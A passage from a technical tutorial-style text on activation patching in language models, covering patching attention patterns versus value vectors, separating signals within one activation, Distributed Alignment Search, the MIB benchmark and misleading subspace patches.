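This is 37.5% for four people and 66% for eight. He and Wu selected their cases from the facts alone, before looking at any output, so they could not keep only the pairs that supported a favoured hypothesis.

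Kadu and colleagues put the requirement in general terms. A set of interventions can distinguish two hypotheses $f$ and $g$ only if $f(z) \neq g(z)$ for at least one internal state $z$ that the interventions produce. A better donor does not always provide such a state. Suppose location A feeds location B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their activations. After a patch at A, B recomputes to $b = ma + c$. After a patch at B, A keeps its normal value $a_0$. The hypotheses

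$$f(a,b) \quad \text{and} \quad f(a,b) + \lambda (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

then agree for every patch at a single location, because one of the brackets is always zero. Separating them requires patching A and B together. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, real connections were irregular enough that single patches never missed such a term completely. But in 171 of the runs, the mean squared difference between the hypotheses was more than ten times larger when both locations changed.

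Donors that should change nothing are worth including even when the prediction seems obvious. He and Wu tested less-trained versions of their model with a donor that had the recipient's facts in a different order, and it changed 13 to 32 of 128 outputs. They traced this to the modules favouring the last matching record when reading their lists, and the effect disappeared in a version that ignores order. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) adds other checks: patching the same activations in at a random position, patching after the model has already answered, and using a donor that names something absent from the recipient's facts, which should not produce a successful lookup.

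It also helps to run the unpatched model on a prompt that contains the hybrid facts. When patched, the less-trained models gave the correct hybrid answer in only 61% to 73% of cases, but their output matched their own unpatched answer to the real hybrid prompt, including its mistakes, in 90% to 96%. Most of the misses were therefore errors the models also made without a patch, and they don't count against the hypothesis. A model can get the donor prompt wrong too, so a test for relaying should compare the patched output with the answer the model actually gave to that prompt.

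Unexpected answers can be informative if the researcher records them. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) patched models that pick the larger of two numbers. In one example, the donor numbers were 99 and 61, and the recipient numbers were 12 and 61. After a patch at the first number, the model answered "12", which is not the larger number in either prompt. A plausible explanation is that the patch conveyed that the first number was larger, and later layers then copied the recipient's first number. The study also has a category for answers that combine the first digit of one candidate with the last digit of another.

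The procedure can also show that a patch did not have the predicted effect. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested whether a multimodal model passes an intermediate result from one step to the next. In one example, the recipient reaches 2 and then adds 3, while the donor reaches 12 and ends with 11. Transferring the donor's intermediate result should produce 12 + 3 = 15. Of 384 patches, 13 changed the answer, but none produced the predicted one. A researcher who counted only changes might have taken those 13 as weak support for the hypothesis. The model could still be computing the intermediate value, since later steps may need a second location to change as well.

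### What short templates leave open

Researchers tend to use short, artificial prompts because the hybrid answer has to be valid. Prakash and colleagues wrote their own stories because existing ones stopped making sense when they changed a single detail. In one existing story, opening a gate causes a flood, so the rest makes no sense if the gate stays closed. For their own stories, they filled four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. But in such stories, the first drink always belongs to the first character and appears in the first sentence, so a pointer to the drink, the character or the sentence would produce the same answer. Models can also mix several retrieval mechanisms when a prompt lists more items.

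All 80 story pairs came from cases that the model answered correctly, and Variengien and Winsor likewise left out tasks that a model could not do well. The results may not apply when a model is unsure or wrong.

The 97% figure comes from a model in which the message is the only route between modules. He and Wu repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer. The model first named a person and later had to find that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the representation of the name raised hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, or 55%. Other routes in the model also carry the name, which may explain some of the remaining cases. Similar restore-and-install tests, on attention patterns instead of queries, succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the patch changed.

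Some evidence suggests that the general pattern extends to more varied text. On BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, Prakash and colleagues found the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the ranges in their own stories. But the subspaces that carried the pointer differed significantly between the two sets. Variengien and Winsor similarly found that some attention heads in Pythia-2.8b helped to produce the name of the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco. A researcher who finds a pointer with one template can look in similar layers with another, but has to identify the heads and subspaces again.

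## Patching where an attention head looks apart from what it copies

You can patch where a head looks (its attention weights) separately from what it copies (its value vectors), but the head multiplies the two together, so the effect of patching both isn't simply the sum of the separate effects.

### Four answers from one head

Suppose a head reads two positions in a prompt. In the recipient, these positions hold "rabbit" and "sock", and the head gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In the donor, they hold "egg" and "tree", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Each object adds ten times its weight to its own logit. The possible patches then have these results:

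| Taken from the donor | rabbit | sock | egg | tree | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | sock |
| Pattern only | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | rabbit |
| Values only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | tree |
| Pattern and values | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | egg |

As in the box example, each case favours a different object: "rabbit" follows the donor's address and "tree" follows the donor's content.

Replacing both raises "egg" by 9. The pattern alone raises it by 0 and the values alone raise it by 1, so the other 8 appear only when both change. Write $A_j$ and $v_j$ for the recipient's weights and values, and $\Delta A_j$ and $\Delta v_j$ for the donor's minus the recipient's. Leaving out the output matrix, the head's output changes by

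$$\sum_j A_j\,\Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_j\,\Delta v_j.$$

For "egg", the three sums are 1, 0 and 8. The 8 is an interaction between the pattern and the values, so it can't be attributed to one more than the other.

This matters when a study divides an effect between the pattern and the values. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* splits the change in a head's output into a value term and an attention term, and includes the interaction in the value term. For "egg", this gives the values 9 and the pattern 0, whereas including the interaction in the attention term would give them 1 and 8. In every model the study tested, removing the value term lowered accuracy more than removing the attention term, but some of that difference may come from the convention.

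Scoring only the donor's own answer has a similar problem. A pattern patch leaves "egg" at zero even in this example, where the pattern determines which object the head selects. Recording all four logits is safer.

### Finding an object after a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses the same objects in a prompt where Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains, so the right answer is "sock". A model could update the contents of the boxes at the swap, or leave them alone and redirect the lookup when it reaches the question. In Gemma-2 9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word "sock" rather than through the boxes, which suggests that the model redirects the lookup.

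Using path patching, Oh and Demberg narrowed the mechanism down to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the model still chose the right object in 89% of cases, compared with 34% when they kept random sets of 38 heads. Seventeen of the 38 seemed to select the address. To test this, they copied these heads' attention patterns at the last token from a donor whose answer was the first object, "egg". The logit of "rabbit", the first object in the recipient, rose by an average of 6.79, while in a companion test the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26. For a group of 11 heads that retrieve the answer, the corresponding changes were +2.17 and −0.29.

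This is a single dissociation, and only the result for "rabbit" is strong evidence. It shows that where the 17 heads attend helps determine which of the recipient's objects the model favours. The small change in "egg" was almost guaranteed, because a pattern patch leaves all the recipient's value vectors unchanged. The companion test also used a different donor, with new objects but the same address, so the patched pattern should hardly have differed from the original. A better control would be the logit of "toy" in the first test, which would show whether the patch raises the logits of all the recipient's objects.

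In some of the other models, patching the patterns of the answer-retrieving heads raised "egg" and lowered "rabbit". The patch contains nothing of the donor's egg, so the rise must come from something other than retrieving it, perhaps a general shift in the logits of object names. Oh and Demberg, however, take the result as a sign that these heads retrieve the object itself.

To complete the dissociation, a researcher would keep the recipient's pattern and insert the donor's value vectors. If the 17 heads copy objects, this should raise "tree" and leave "rabbit" alone. But Oh and Demberg think these heads pass the resolved address to the answer-retrieving heads, which use it in their queries. If so, the donor's values would carry the donor's address, and "rabbit" would rise again. Both patches would then change the same outcome, so there would be no double dissociation even though the heads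 both select and copy.

Gandikota and colleagues ran both halves of such an experiment on the model that names the letter inside a given shape. At the last token, 32 "gaze heads" read the letter from the image. In 74.0% of cases, replacing these heads' queries with the donor's made the model answer with the recipient's letter in the panel the donor asked about. In 93.7% of cases, replacing the image values they read with the donor's made it answer with the donor's letter in the panel the recipient asked about. Patching random heads produced these answers in about 2% of cases at most.

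The model gives one answer per run, so the value patch could have produced the letter expected from the query patch in at most 6.3% of cases, and the query patch could have produced the letter expected from the value patch in at most 26%. Each patch therefore produced its own expected letter much more often than the other's, whatever the exact rates for the other letter. Only logits would show whether either patch also made the other letter slightly more likely. Gandikota and colleagues selected the 32 heads for the effect of their queries, using separate image pairs, so the search did not favour heads whose values carry the letter.

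### Heads that copy what they read

The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small are the best-known example of heads that copy whatever they attend to. To support this description, Wang and colleagues compared the attention a head gave to a name with how strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, and found a correlation above 0.81 on 500 sentences. The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since both quantities might depend on which name is correct.

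Their other test, which produced the copying rate of over 95% reported earlier, uses the head's weights and no attention. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that puts all its attention on that name, whether or not the name is the right answer. The simulation isn't exact, because the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, and many other components have added to the vector by the time they read it.

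Two other heads attend to the same names as the name movers but lower the logits of the names they read. Someone who saw only the attention patterns would have classed them as name movers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the name they read was among the top five predictions in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head treated the same way.

GPT-2's architecture also strengthens the path-patching evidence that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues didn't test the keys, which they expected to contain little information about the task. But the S-inhibition heads write at the last token, after the names, and GPT-2 passes information only forwards, so their output can't change the keys or values at the names. It can change only the name movers' queries and the last token's own key and value.

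### What queries and keys encode

A pattern patch copies the finished weights, so it can't show whether the donor's query or its keys made them different. Patching the queries and keys separately can. When the model that reads image strips processes the word for the requested shape, some heads match that word against the panels. Suppose the recipient asks for the star and the donor asks for the heart, in an image with the shapes in another order. Gandikota and colleagues obtained these results:

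| Taken from the donor | Letter the model gives, always from the recipient's image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The one in the recipient's heart | 81.0% |
| Image keys | The one in the panel where the donor has its star | 83.1% |
| Both | The one in the panel where the donor has its heart | 95.0% |

The queries therefore carry the request, and the keys carry the layout. Replacing both gives a head nearly all of the donor's attention pattern, so patching the pattern itself would have shown only their combined effect, in the last row.

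Patching the gaze heads' queries, by contrast, moved the answer to the donor's panel rather than to the recipient's heart, so by this stage the query specifies a place, not a shape. If the donor had used the recipient's layout, a query for the place and a query for the shape would have led to the same letter.

Oh and Demberg tried to identify the content of a query more directly. They proposed that the model gives each box and its object a shared code, or binding ID, and that a head finds the object by matching the ID in its query to the ID in a key. They averaged the queries from 100 prompts with different words, separately for each ID, and took the difference between two averages as the direction that turns one ID into the other. They did the same for the keys. Adding these differences to the 17 heads in Gemma-2 9B had the following effects:

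| Shifted from one ID to the other | Change in attention | Change in answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | +0.48 |
| Query | +2.66 | +4.25 |
| Keys of the boxes | +1.92 | +0.04 |
| Keys of the objects | +2.25 | +4.35 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | +1.57 |

The change in attention is the change in the log ratio of attention to the new ID over attention to the original ID, so +2.66 means the ratio grew about 14-fold. The change in answer is the change in the difference between the new object's logit and the original object's logit.

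The last row is the most specific test of matching. If a head compares the ID in its query with the ID in a key, shifting both should restore the match. Attention did return to about its original balance, but the answer was still shifted by 1.57, more than the random direction shifted it. Queries and keys can affect the answer only through attention, so the average attention ratio must miss something, perhaps a few influential heads in which the two shifts did not cancel.

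Shifting only the box keys changed attention by a factor of almost seven but did not change the answer. The same happened in two Llama models. Apparently the value vectors at the box tokens contribute little to the choice between the objects, so how the heads divide their attention among those tokens has little effect on that choice.

Two things limit the binding-ID account. The first box and object always occupy the same place in these prompts, so the directions might encode position in the text rather than a binding ID. The match was also clear in only one of four models. It was much weaker in Gemma-3 12B, and in the Llama models shifting the query alone had little effect, while shifting the query and keys together still moved attention.

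### The letter heads in Chinchilla

In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues had already faced the problem of describing queries and keys when they studied the heads in Chinchilla that find the label of the correct option (A, B, C or D) and copy it into the answer. The query has to specify the correct option, but it could do so by position ("the third item") or by label ("the item labelled C"), and both descriptions pick out the same option.

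To isolate the relevant part, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over 1,024 prompts and the remainder:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta.$$

The first two terms are equal for all four labels, so they can't influence the choice between labels. The third would matter if the head used the same query for every question, such as a query for a "correct label" feature, and the correct label's key had that feature. Only the last term contained significant information about the correct label, so the head matches a query specific to the question with a key specific to the label.

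They then compressed the remainders to three dimensions. Patching the attention computed from the compressed queries and keys worked as well as using the full ones. The keys formed four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, and the queries for each answer pointed towards the corresponding cluster. This is a large simplification, but the clusters could still represent letters, ranks or something else, because the centers of any four clusters span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

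Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, tests whether the heads encode an item's position in the list or its letter. The compressed attention should work as before if they encode only position, and fail completely if they encode only the letter. In practice, it recovered between a third and half of the loss. Queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but were closer to the average. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the heads use a partly general code for list position along with something specific to A, B, C and D. Lists with unusual labels may also have been so rare in training that the model's code for list position is weaker for them.

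Chinchilla had even more trouble with options labelled 1 to 4. It did poorly on them even without a patch, and the letter heads didn't seem to help. An informal check suggested that the values at the numbers were intact but the heads put almost no attention on them, which would mean the problem was in the routing rather than the content.

Absolute position is a less likely explanation here than in the box prompts, because the donor and recipient questions differed in length and so had their labels at different token positions. This also meant that Lieberum and colleagues couldn't copy attention weights position by position. Instead, they inserted the donor's query at the last token and its keys at the four labels, and let the head compute new weights.

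The evidence about values is weaker. Compressed values worked badly with other labels, as expected if they encode particular letters, but almost any compression fitted to four letters would fail on new ones. The heads do raise the logit of the letter they read. A direct test would patch only the values, using a donor whose labels appear in a different order, such as C, A, D, B. If the values encode letters, the model should answer "A" when attention is still on the recipient's second option.

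### Setting attention by hand and shuffling values

A researcher can sometimes change where a head reads without a donor, by setting its attention directly. In the introspection study, a model reports which of ten positions received an inserted concept, and one or two "router heads" help choose the answer. The researchers set these heads' attention at the final token to 1 on the token after a different candidate and 0 everywhere else, leaving the value vectors unchanged. Qwen then named the new position in 63.2% of trials, Llama in 70.0% and Gemma in 36.0%.

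Nothing had been added at the position the heads now read, but the model still named that position using what the heads copied from it. The information needed to name the position must therefore be available in ordinary value vectors. The router heads' attention would then normally determine which position the model identifies as changed. Patching attention only partly controlled Gemma's answers, 27.6% of which still named the original position. When the labels were digits in their usual order, Gemma named the original position more often than the new one.

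Setting the attention weights by hand gives exact control over where the head looks, but a weight of 1 on one position may be more extreme than anything the head produces on its own, and it excludes every other position the head would have read from. A pattern taken from a donor run is at least one that the model can produce.

Another option is to keep a head's attention weights fixed and shuffle the value vectors among the positions. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied how three Pythia models infer a rule from examples in the prompt, and found heads that push against the correct label. Removing these "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In each of six settings, Wang applied the shuffle to the canceller with the most negative contribution, which removed 52% to 83% of that contribution.

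Fixing the weights makes this look like a test of content as opposed to routing, but it can't separate them. For any reordering $\pi$ of the positions,

$$\sum_j A_j\, v_{\pi(j)} = \sum_j A_{\pi^{-1}(j)}\, v_j,$$

so shuffling the values has exactly the same effect on the head's output as shuffling the weights the opposite way. In the opening example, exchanging the values of "rabbit" and "sock" gives the same logits as the pattern patch. The experiment shows that it matters which value receives which weight. To test the values themselves, a researcher has to bring in values from another prompt. Wang also measured the head's direct contribution to the labels' logits, and not how the shuffle changed the model's final answer.

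Wang's comparison of attention with contribution is more informative. It shows that the tokens that receive the most attention need not supply most of a head's output. The cancellers gave 9 to 17 percentage points less attention to the example labels than the heads that support the correct answer did, and more to the punctuation that formats the prompt. Yet for 20 of the 27 cancellers, the examples and the query contributed more to the output than the punctuation and the start-of-text token did.

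Attention sinks are an extreme case, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes two explanations for them in transformers that process images. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing to contribute can put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Alternatively, the token may have a substantial value that the head sends to every position. The attention patterns look alike, but the study told the two kinds apart by how much each intervention changed the model's final representation of the image:

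| Intervention | Sink with a near-zero value | Sink with a shared value |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Insert a sink value from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Insert the value of an ordinary token | Larger change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Larger change | Large change |

The second row shows that the shared-value sinks send out much the same thing for every image. A researcher who had only swapped values between images might have concluded that neither kind of sink contributes anything. In the last row, taking attention away from a near-zero sink is disruptive because the weight has to go to other tokens, and the head then copies from tokens to which it previously gave little attention.

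### Important heads whose attention barely moves

A head can matter for choosing between two sources of information even if its attention shifts little between them. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports an example from a study that shows a model a blue strawberry and asks either what colour it is or what colour strawberries usually are. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the causally important heads gave more of their attention to the image when the question was about the image, by an average of 0.19 to 0.24. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, the difference was only 0.05.

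PaliGemma's heads were at least as important. Removing the main group changed 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, and 89% in the 10-billion-parameter version. The study concludes that these heads keep reading from the image, where the representations change with the question. If so, most of the difference reaches the heads through their value vectors, and comparing only attention patterns would miss it.

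The measurement leaves some doubt because it adds up attention over the whole image, so a head could move its attention from the strawberry to the background without changing the total. The patches in the study also replaced each head's entire output. A more direct test would patch the values with the pattern fixed, and then the pattern with the values fixed. If the study is right, only the value patch should change PaliGemma's answer, while the pattern patch should have a clear effect in the other two models.

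### What a fixed pattern hides

Holding an attention pattern fixed removes one route by which a change can reach the answer. This helps isolate the other route, but it can make an important cause look irrelevant. In the image-strip model, patching the heads that match the requested shape moves the answer to the donor's panel in 86% of cases. When Gandikota and colleagues also held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model gave the recipient's own answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held random heads' queries instead, the patch still moved the answer to the donor's panel in 86.5%.

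Together, these runs show that the pointer acts through the gaze heads' queries. If someone had held those queries fixed from the start as a precaution, the earlier heads would have appeared to do almost nothing. It is better to run the experiment both with the queries fixed and with them free to change, and compare the results.

How much of the network to hold fixed also matters. For the relay heads, whose values carry a pointer, a value patch still works if it freezes only those heads' patterns. Freezing every pattern in the model would stop later heads from using the pointer, so the relay heads' values would wrongly appear to contain nothing useful.

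A pattern patch has the opposite limitation, because it intervenes at the head and doesn't show what produced the pattern. Finding the cause requires tracing back to the components that write to the query or the keys, as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. The same uncertainty then applies to those components, which may have produced the information or copied it from elsewhere.

A successful query patch shows that the query matters, but not which information in it matters, because the patch replaces the whole query. Identifying that information requires donor and recipient prompts that distinguish between the candidate variables. For example, adding filler of varying length to the box prompts would separate the order of the boxes from their position in the text. Changing the donor is not always enough, because one query can carry several variables at once. The S-inhibition heads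 supply the name movers with both the repeated name and its position, so patching the whole query changes both.

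## Separating several signals carried by one activation

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each signal separately, without knowing how the activation encodes either one, by using donors that change one signal and leave the other alone.

### Varying the name and the position independently

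Take the usual recipient, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is "John", and it comes second in the opening clause. In a donor, the repeated name can come either first or second, and it can be "John", "Mary" or a name that doesn't occur in the recipient. Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of all the S-inhibition heads from each of the six kinds of donor. The table gives the mean logit difference between "Mary" and "John" after the patch:

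| Repeated name in the donor | Comes second, as in the recipient | Comes first |
|---|---|---|
| John | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Mary | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The first donor has the same two signals as the recipient, so 3.55 is also the value without a patch. Moving from left to right changes only the position and lowers the logit difference by 4.63 on average (4.54, 4.41 and 4.93). Moving from the top row to the bottom changes only the name and lowers it by 1.98 on average (1.78 and 2.17). The position has more than twice the effect of the name. Of the two changes, only reversing the position is enough to give "John" the higher logit.

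The two effects nearly add up, because position has about the same effect in every row. Let $P$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let $T$ be 1 for "John", 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". Wang and colleagues approximate the logit difference by

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

with a mean error of 7% of the unpatched value. All six measurements are slightly above the formula's predictions, and adding a constant of 0.28 would remove most of the error. Something other than these two signals may therefore give "Mary" a small advantage.

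According to Wang and colleagues, the name signal makes the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal makes them avoid the position of the first "John", whatever name is there, and neither signal contains the answer.

The design can separate only the variables it varies. "Position" could mean the place in the text, the order of the two names, or the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after), so the signal doesn't depend on the place in the text. Wang and colleagues suspect the signal is mostly the distance. Patching from donors that change the distance but keep the order would test this.

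They also used the method to find where the position signal comes from. This time they patched the duplicate-token heads together with the induction heads, which also record where the repeated name first occurred. Donors with a different position produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while donors with different names in the same positions produced less than 8%. The position signal therefore comes from these earlier heads, and the name signal must come mostly from elsewhere.

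### Three pointers in one activation

Prakash and colleagues studied stories with two or three characters and found that the model retrieves a drink by its place in the order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether models still do this in longer lists and found that they combine three kinds of pointer.

In their recipient, the list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor, the list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Copying the residual stream at the last token could have four results:

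| What the patched activation carries | Where it leads in the recipient | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the list ("second") | The second pair, Joe and jam | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to the word "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's pair, as without a patch | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea". So the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose activation also encodes "tea".

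The answer "pie" is still ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the finished answer. As a control, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donors whose answer, such as "cod", doesn't occur in the recipient. The model should then output "cod" if the patch copied the finished answer, but not if it copied a pointer, because the recipient has no "cod" to point to. In Gemma-2 2B, a patch in the last layer before retrieval didn't produce "cod", while a patch one layer later did. The later patch's success also rules out the possibility that the model suppresses words missing from the prompt.

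In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the positional signal was imprecise there. The other two mechanisms were more precise. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the requested word came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the requested word came last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture of mechanisms in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

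They summarised it in a formula for the logit of the word in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups the three pointers lead to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The width of the curve and the last two weights vary with position. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2 2B's average probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability.

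Much of that difference comes from the blur. With the bell curve alone, the score was between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for. The formula also leaves out some interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. For example, the lexical pointer had a stronger effect when it led to a group near the positional pointer's group, and a weaker effect when it led to one near the reflexive pointer's group.

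### Patching part of an activation

Donors with independent variables show that an activation carries several signals, but each patch still replaces the whole activation. To change one signal in place, a researcher has to find the subspace that carries it. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + V V^\top (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}).$$

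This gives the activation the donor's values within the subspace and keeps the recipient's values in every perpendicular direction.

The best-known way to find such a subspace is Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. The researcher writes down an algorithm with a named variable, such as the position of the repeated name, and decides how many dimensions to give it. DAS rotates the activation, swaps that number of coordinates between donor and recipient, and rotates the result back. It learns the rotation by gradient descent and leaves the language model unchanged. The training objective is to minimise

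$$-\sum \log p(y^* \mid \text{recipient, patch}),$$

where $y^*$ is the answer that the algorithm gives when its variable takes the donor's value. If the donor reverses the position, $y^*$ is "John". If it keeps the position, $y^*$ is "Mary". The training data need both kinds of pair, because otherwise a direction that always favours "John" would do well.

An alternative to a rotation is to keep the coordinates as they are and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. The coordinates can be single neurons, principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set).

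Both methods are trained on the model's answers, so they can find a subspace that produces the right answers in the wrong way. One basic control is to test the subspace on names and sentence templates that weren't in the training data. Another is to ask the model about something the patch shouldn't change. If a subspace carries only a city's country, patching it should change the answer about the country but not the answer about the language.

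### Finding a pathway and finding a variable

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods separately on finding the connections a task depends on and on finding a particular variable.

In the first track, each method ranks all the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, patches the rest from a donor, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is perfect. The best method overall used gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection. It scored between 0.00 and 0.22 across tasks and models, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking.

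Patching each connection directly wasn't always better than approximating its effect. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, patching scored 0.49 and the approximation scored 0.03, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the slower patching method on too few examples, or that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when many change at once.

The second track includes multiple-choice questions, where one variable is the position of the correct option and another is its letter. The donor prompt differs from the recipient in both. If the patch transfers only the position, the model should answer with the letter that the recipient prompt shows at the donor's position. If it transfers the letter, the model should answer with the donor's letter. In the best layer of Gemma-2, DAS produced the predicted answer in 96% of cases for the position and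 100% for the letter. Patching the whole residual stream also reached 100% for the letter, but only 69% for the position. DAS did best on average over all the tasks, and sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than single neurons.

Success on one track doesn't guarantee success on the other. For arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the best circuits scored 0.00, which means they gave an almost perfect account of which connections matter. But no method could reliably find the variable that records whether to carry a one in addition. Patching this variable from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25", for example, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best result for this kind of patch was 66%, and results in Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The models may not use such a variable, or they may encode it in a form that these methods can't find.

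Mueller and colleagues also returned to the S-inhibition heads. The best division by whole heads assigned the position to three of them and the name to the fourth. Subspaces found by DAS did somewhat better, reducing the mean squared error from 2.26 to 1.93 for the position and from 2.67 to 2.19 for the name. With an error of 1.93, predictions were still typically off by about 1.4 logits, so the separation is far from exact.

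### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise the main objection to subspace patching in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They argue that a patch can produce exactly the predicted change in the answer through a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden values and then computes the output $y$:

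$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect, so it is disconnected. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5:

| Patched from the donor | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
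| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$. Along this direction, the donor's activation is $5/\sqrt{2}$ and the recipient's is $1/\sqrt{2}$. The patch multiplies the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, by the direction, which adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the recipient's hidden values. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, but the patch adds half of it to $h_2$, where it affects the output. No input to the network could produce the resulting hidden values, $(3, 2, 1)$. Patching all of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has no effect, even though the misleading direction lies in the space they span.

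Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal in the MLP of layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. Its hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also searched the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows by how much each patch reduced the logit difference, where anything above 100% means that the model preferred "John" on average:

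| Patched from the donor | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 14% | 128% |
| Only the remaining part | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, one direction had a clear effect although patching everything slightly helped the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. In the residual stream, all the patches except the last had similar effects. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so here "the part that later computation reads" means the part read by the name movers' queries.)

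Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names and templates, so overfitting alone doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so they expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, whatever those MLPs have learned. In GPT2-XL, similar patches changed the model's answers to factual questions, which may help explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

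Makelov and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence than the model's final answer. They recommend patching the whole component as well as the direction, and testing the direction without its disconnected part. They also recommend searching the residual stream, where earlier components can't bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. Their own residual-stream direction passed these checks. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it was close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

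### The reply

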